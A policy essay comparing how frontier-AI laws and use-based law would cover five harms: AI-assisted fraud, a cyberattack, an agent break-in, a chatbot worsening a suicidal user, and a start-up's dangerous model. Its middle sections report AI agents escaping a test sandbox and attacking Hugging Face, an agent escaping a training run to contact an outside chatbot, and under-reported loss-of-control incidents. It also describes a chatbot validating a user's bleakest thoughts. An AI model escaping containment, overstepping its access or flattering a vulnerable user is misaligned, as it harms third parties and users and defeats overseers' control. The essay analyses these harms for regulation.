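Faked sexual images are one example of a harm that falls between the laws on frontier models and the laws on how people use AI. Here are five more cases:

- Criminals use a model to write scam messages and take $900 million from 100,000 people in separate incidents.
- Attackers use a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP to plan a cyberattack that does $300 million of damage.
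- An AI agent breaks into a company's computers without injuring anyone.
- A chatbot worsens one user's suicidal state over several months.
- A start-up with $15 million in revenue trains a frontier model that can help a novice make a nerve agent.

Unless otherwise stated, the developer in each case is a large American company that trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and also sells access to it in Europe. The table shows whether each law would require the developer to look for the risk beforehand or report the event afterwards. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, so its column shows what would be required if Congress passed it.

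| Harm | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Use-based and general law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million fraud | Possibly, as harmful manipulation | No | No | Fraud law applies to the criminals |
| $300 million cyberattack | Only if the Commission designates the model | No | No | Computer-crime law applies to the attackers |
| Break-in by an agent | Must assess the risk; duty to report is arguable | Must assess the risk; probably no duty to report | Must assess the risk and report within 72 hours | Consumer and nuisance law may apply to the developer |
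| Chatbot and suicidal user | Must report death or serious harm to health | No | No | Companion-chatbot law and liability |
| Start-up's dangerous model | Full duties, if it offers the model in the EU | Basic duties, without fines | Basic duties, with fines and emergency orders | Very little until someone uses the model |

### The fraud and the cyberattack

The fraud costs each victim $9,000 on average. SB 53 lists theft by false pretences as a cause of catastrophic risk, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here criminals are in charge. The damage must also come from a single incident, and no single theft comes near the $1 billion threshold, so the fraud wouldn't count even if the total doubled to $1.8 billion. The FRONTIER Act has the same two conditions.

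The EU's Code of Practice is a little more promising because harmful manipulation is one of its four specified risks, and 100,000 people might be a large enough group. But the provider could argue, as with the Grok images, that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

Prosecutors can treat the thefts as one event, because the federal wire fraud statute punishes a "scheme" to defraud, however many victims it has. But the police have to find the criminals, who may be abroad, and by then the money is probably gone. The company that runs the model might notice hundreds of accounts writing similar messages well before any bank or police force sees the pattern, but none of the American frontier laws requires it to look.

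The cyberattack fails several tests. The model used about a thirtieth of the American compute threshold, the damage is less than a third of the harm threshold, and people directed the attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a cyber weapon would count as a qualifying cause, but the compute and harm thresholds would still exclude the case. Changing only the compute threshold to cover capable small models would therefore still leave the attack excluded.

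In the EU, the Commission could designate the model despite its low training compute, and the provider would then have to assess the risk of cyber offence. This could help prevent the attack only if the Commission designated the model beforehand. Otherwise, the provider would have no duty to report the attack, and might never hear about it if the attacker had downloaded the model.

### The Hugging Face breach

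The break-in is based on a real event in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators think the agents were looking for material connected with the test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind.

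SB 53 was already in force, and OpenAI's revenue is far above the threshold for a large frontier developer. If the models were above the compute threshold, which seems likely, the breach fits two of the law's listed causes, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the breach falls short of the harm the law requires, since nobody died and the five datasets are worth less than a billion dollars.

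The duty to report a loss of control didn't apply either, because it requires "death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That leaves the clause on models that deceive their developer. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't have applied, since this test was about hacking. But escaping through a software flaw isn't obviously deception. The case for a report would have been much stronger if the agents had sent false information to OpenAI's monitors.

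So OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it had no duty to tell California about a days-long attack by its own agents. The company announced the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI had to follow its own safety framework, including the part on internal use of its models, and a prosecutor could argue that it didn't. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and a violation is hard to prove when the commitments are vague.

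In the EU, OpenAI's duty to assess loss of control didn't depend on any damage. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The Commission's examples of reportable security breaches involve a model's parameters getting out, not a model attacking someone else. The agents also ran mainly on an internal research model, and the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. In any case, the AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August.

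Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, even though nobody was hurt. The US House text would also have let the Under Secretary order an extra independent assessment of a very large developer after such an incident. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the government would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk.

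Computer-crime law fits this case poorly because it normally punishes a person who meant to break in, and nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under much older and more general law. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, includes an accusation that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

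Neither claim requires fifty victims or a billion dollars in damage. California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs its benefit to society. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

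If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to test its models more safely, which would prevent future harm as well as punish the company for past conduct. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. The penalty for breaking SB 53 can be 400 times as large. If the court counted each of 80 alleged incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person who read one.

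The state is far from certain to win, and no court has yet ruled on any of this. The nuisance claim seems the riskier of the two, because the state must connect tests inside one company to a danger to the public. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

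The suit also suggests that the reporting rules had missed many incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told state investigators of more than 80, though not all of them were successful attacks. In one of the alleged incidents, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

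In response to the breach, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading AI companies for a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They didn't want the pact to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

### The chatbot and the suicidal user

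Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night for five months. The chatbot keeps agreeing with his bleakest thoughts, and he gets worse, though no single answer would shock a reader.

The American frontier laws do not cover his case. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could, but a decline over five months has no obvious date on which it becomes an incident, and the provider may never learn of it.

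Companion-chatbot laws come much closer to covering these harms. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must also regularly remind users it knows are children to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law has no compute or revenue threshold, and the operator must comply before any harm occurs.

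A protocol like this works best when a user mentions suicide, which the man might not do until the fifth month, or at all. A stricter bill, AB 1064, dealt more directly with what happened to him. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, it would have barred children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or validating the child at the expense of accuracy or safety. Newsom vetoed the bill, which wouldn't have protected an adult anyway. A later proposed ballot initiative revived the idea of banning companion chatbots for children in some cases and letting people sue (Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025)).

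Liability law is the remaining recourse for these harms. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over chatbot harms before California sued over the breach. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, has ten counts and relies on consumer law, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). British Columbia is suing over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)).

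These suits reach the developer because OpenAI runs the chatbot itself. If a small company had built the chatbot on someone else's model, the man's family might find that the company had no money and that the model's developer denied responsibility. The family would also have to show that the chatbot made him worse, when he was already lonely and unwell. Such claims may become somewhat easier in the EU, where a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

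Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, criticize California's expert group for leaving liability out of its advice on frontier policy. They expect court cases to take from a few years to more than a decade. They are right that this is slow, but they overstate the gap in saying that Californians lack strong protection against scams, deepfakes and discrimination. California had already given people new civil remedies against digital copies of their voices and faces. The liability in SB 1047, whose veto they regret, applied only to harms involving mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, so it would not have helped victims of ordinary scams.

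### Rules on automated decisions

Colorado has a statute on automated decision-making, California has regulations, and Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment. These rules mostly concern decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. From January 2027, a business in California that leaves such a decision to software must tell people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

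These rules are far more useful than a frontier law to a tenant unfairly rejected by a landlord's software. But they don't help with any of the five harms, because none of those cases involves a decision about the victim's job or home. Use-based law is a collection of separate rules, each with its own scope test, so a harm outside frontier law may not fall under any of them.

### The start-up's dangerous model

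The start-up's low revenue keeps it in the bottom tier under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so neither requires it to test whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent. The Secretary of Commerce could stop the release with an emergency order, but only if someone discovered the danger and told the government. Perhaps nobody will test the model if the start-up doesn't.

The AI Act would require an assessment whatever the start-up's revenue, but not if the start-up never offers its model in the EU.

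Use-based law is weakest here, because the first serious use of the model could be a massacre. Prosecutors could charge the attacker, and the victims' families could sue the start-up, but only afterward. The threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent when the possible damage far exceeds the company's value, because a firm worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, whether an attacker uses its model to kill ten people or ten thousand.

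### Should the rules stay separate?

Maldonado wants the definition of frontier AI to change as capabilities change, and she wants frontier law to stay narrow. She argues that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong under laws on how people use AI, and that including them in frontier law would turn the frontier category into a "catch-all".

The chatbot case partly supports her, because many companion apps could run on models far below any compute threshold. A suicide rule in SB 53 would not cover those apps, but a separate chatbot law does. Specialists in nerve agents are also unlikely to be the right people to assess the software a landlord uses.

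The best reply is that her division assumes other laws adequately cover the harms it leaves to them. Her examples, the rules on automated decisions and employment, don't help with any of these five harms. She also says such rules apply to how people use a system "rather than how they build it". But a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user comes partly from training, which someone who only uses the chatbot can't change. Companion-chatbot laws avoid this problem by regulating the product. Keeping the laws separate therefore seems right, as long as the separate laws can also impose duties on developers.

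### When small harms add up

Another objection to a narrow frontier law is that many small harms can add up to a large one. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and a lead author on the paper by Hacker and colleagues, calls this accumulative risk. On her account, AI could cause a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken institutions, until they collapse under a shock that a healthier society would have survived. A law that addresses only single incidents could miss this process.

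A large total loss isn't enough to show systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite an OECD report that used car accidents as an example of a risk with only an isolated impact on society, although accidents kill a great many people in total. They explain that systemic risk in finance depends on connections, as when one bank's failure causes losses at another. If the 100,000 frauds are independent, the harm is only their combined cost of $900 million. They become systemic if they damage something people share. For example, people might stop believing calls from their bank and ignore a real warning during a crisis.

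Accumulative risk is therefore plausible for some frauds, but hard to write into a law on frontier models. Under SB 53, a developer assesses the risk from its own models. If ten companies' models each contribute a tenth of the scams, each company can truthfully say that its share alone wouldn't bring down the banking system. Someone who can see the whole economy, such as a financial regulator, is better placed to measure the total.

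Small harms can also justify safety rules without being systemic. American law makes manufacturers fit seat belts, even though most crashes injure only a few people. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have compared AI safeguards to seat-belt and traffic laws in arguing that society as a whole should become more resilient. The comparison also supports placing duties on manufacturers. Rules like that would probably address the fraud and the chatbot better than a wider definition of catastrophe would.

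### Are the harm thresholds too high?

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model could pose a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage and still fall short of the $1 billion threshold for federal intervention in Anthropic's draft bill. Described this way, the threshold sounds indefensible, because a court could not use that law to prevent the damage.

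The best defence of a high threshold is that the cutoff matters less when a company plans its safeguards. Nobody can predict whether a cyberattack will cost $900 million or $1.1 billion, so a developer that takes the larger risk seriously will prepare for the smaller one as well. A low threshold would also make developers write formal assessments of fairly ordinary crimes, and could let officials shut down a model over a bad but recoverable loss.

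This defence works for frameworks and shutdowns, but not for incident reports. Reports take little effort, and governments learn from smaller incidents that a larger one is coming. The FRONTIER Act seems better designed because it requires a catastrophic risk for an emergency order but sets no minimum damage for a report on loss of control.

In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in September, a coalition calls for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. These measures would help with the start-up's model if they applied to small developers. They wouldn't help with the fraud or the suicidal user unless the standards covered harms below the catastrophic level.

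### Linked incidents, near misses and cross-references

Counting linked incidents together is one way to deal with the fraud. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk by damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law kept only "single incident". Under the draft's wording, the 100,000 thefts would probably have counted as one scheme, but the total damage would still have been $100 million below the threshold.

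It is harder to decide which incidents to count together. If they only need to involve the same model, a popular chatbot will eventually pass any threshold because so many people use it. If the same criminals must be behind them, the law covers organised fraud but leaves out the gradual build-up of unrelated harms that worries Kasirzadeh. Requiring the same criminals seems more workable, because the developer can sometimes see that a group of accounts is working together. But it usually can't see how much the victims lost, so banks or the police would have to supply the figures.

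Near-miss reporting would do the most to address the break-in. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, even when there was no crash. California could do something similar by deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from SB 53's clause on loss of control. The state's whistleblower rules already go slightly further on stolen weights, where property damage is enough, but they too require death or injury for loss of control (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*).

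Requiring reports only when an agent leaves its test environment and gains access to someone else's computers would help avoid overwhelming officials with reports about agents that briefly did something odd. Even if all the 80 or so incidents at OpenAI had qualified, a small office could have read that many reports. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so companies wouldn't have to disclose every mistake publicly, but the public might hear about a series of near misses only as a number in an annual summary.

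Maldonado also suggests cross-references between the laws, where appropriate. SB 53 already has one kind, which lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule that developers can follow to comply with the state's. The office can also pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government. A companion-chatbot law could add another link by requiring operators that learn of a suicide to tell the developer of the underlying model. The developer might then notice the same pattern across several apps.

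A cross-reference between laws can only pass on information that one of them already requires someone to collect. If attackers download a small model and use it to cause $300 million in damage, no frontier law requires the model's developer to investigate, and the victim may never find out which model they used.
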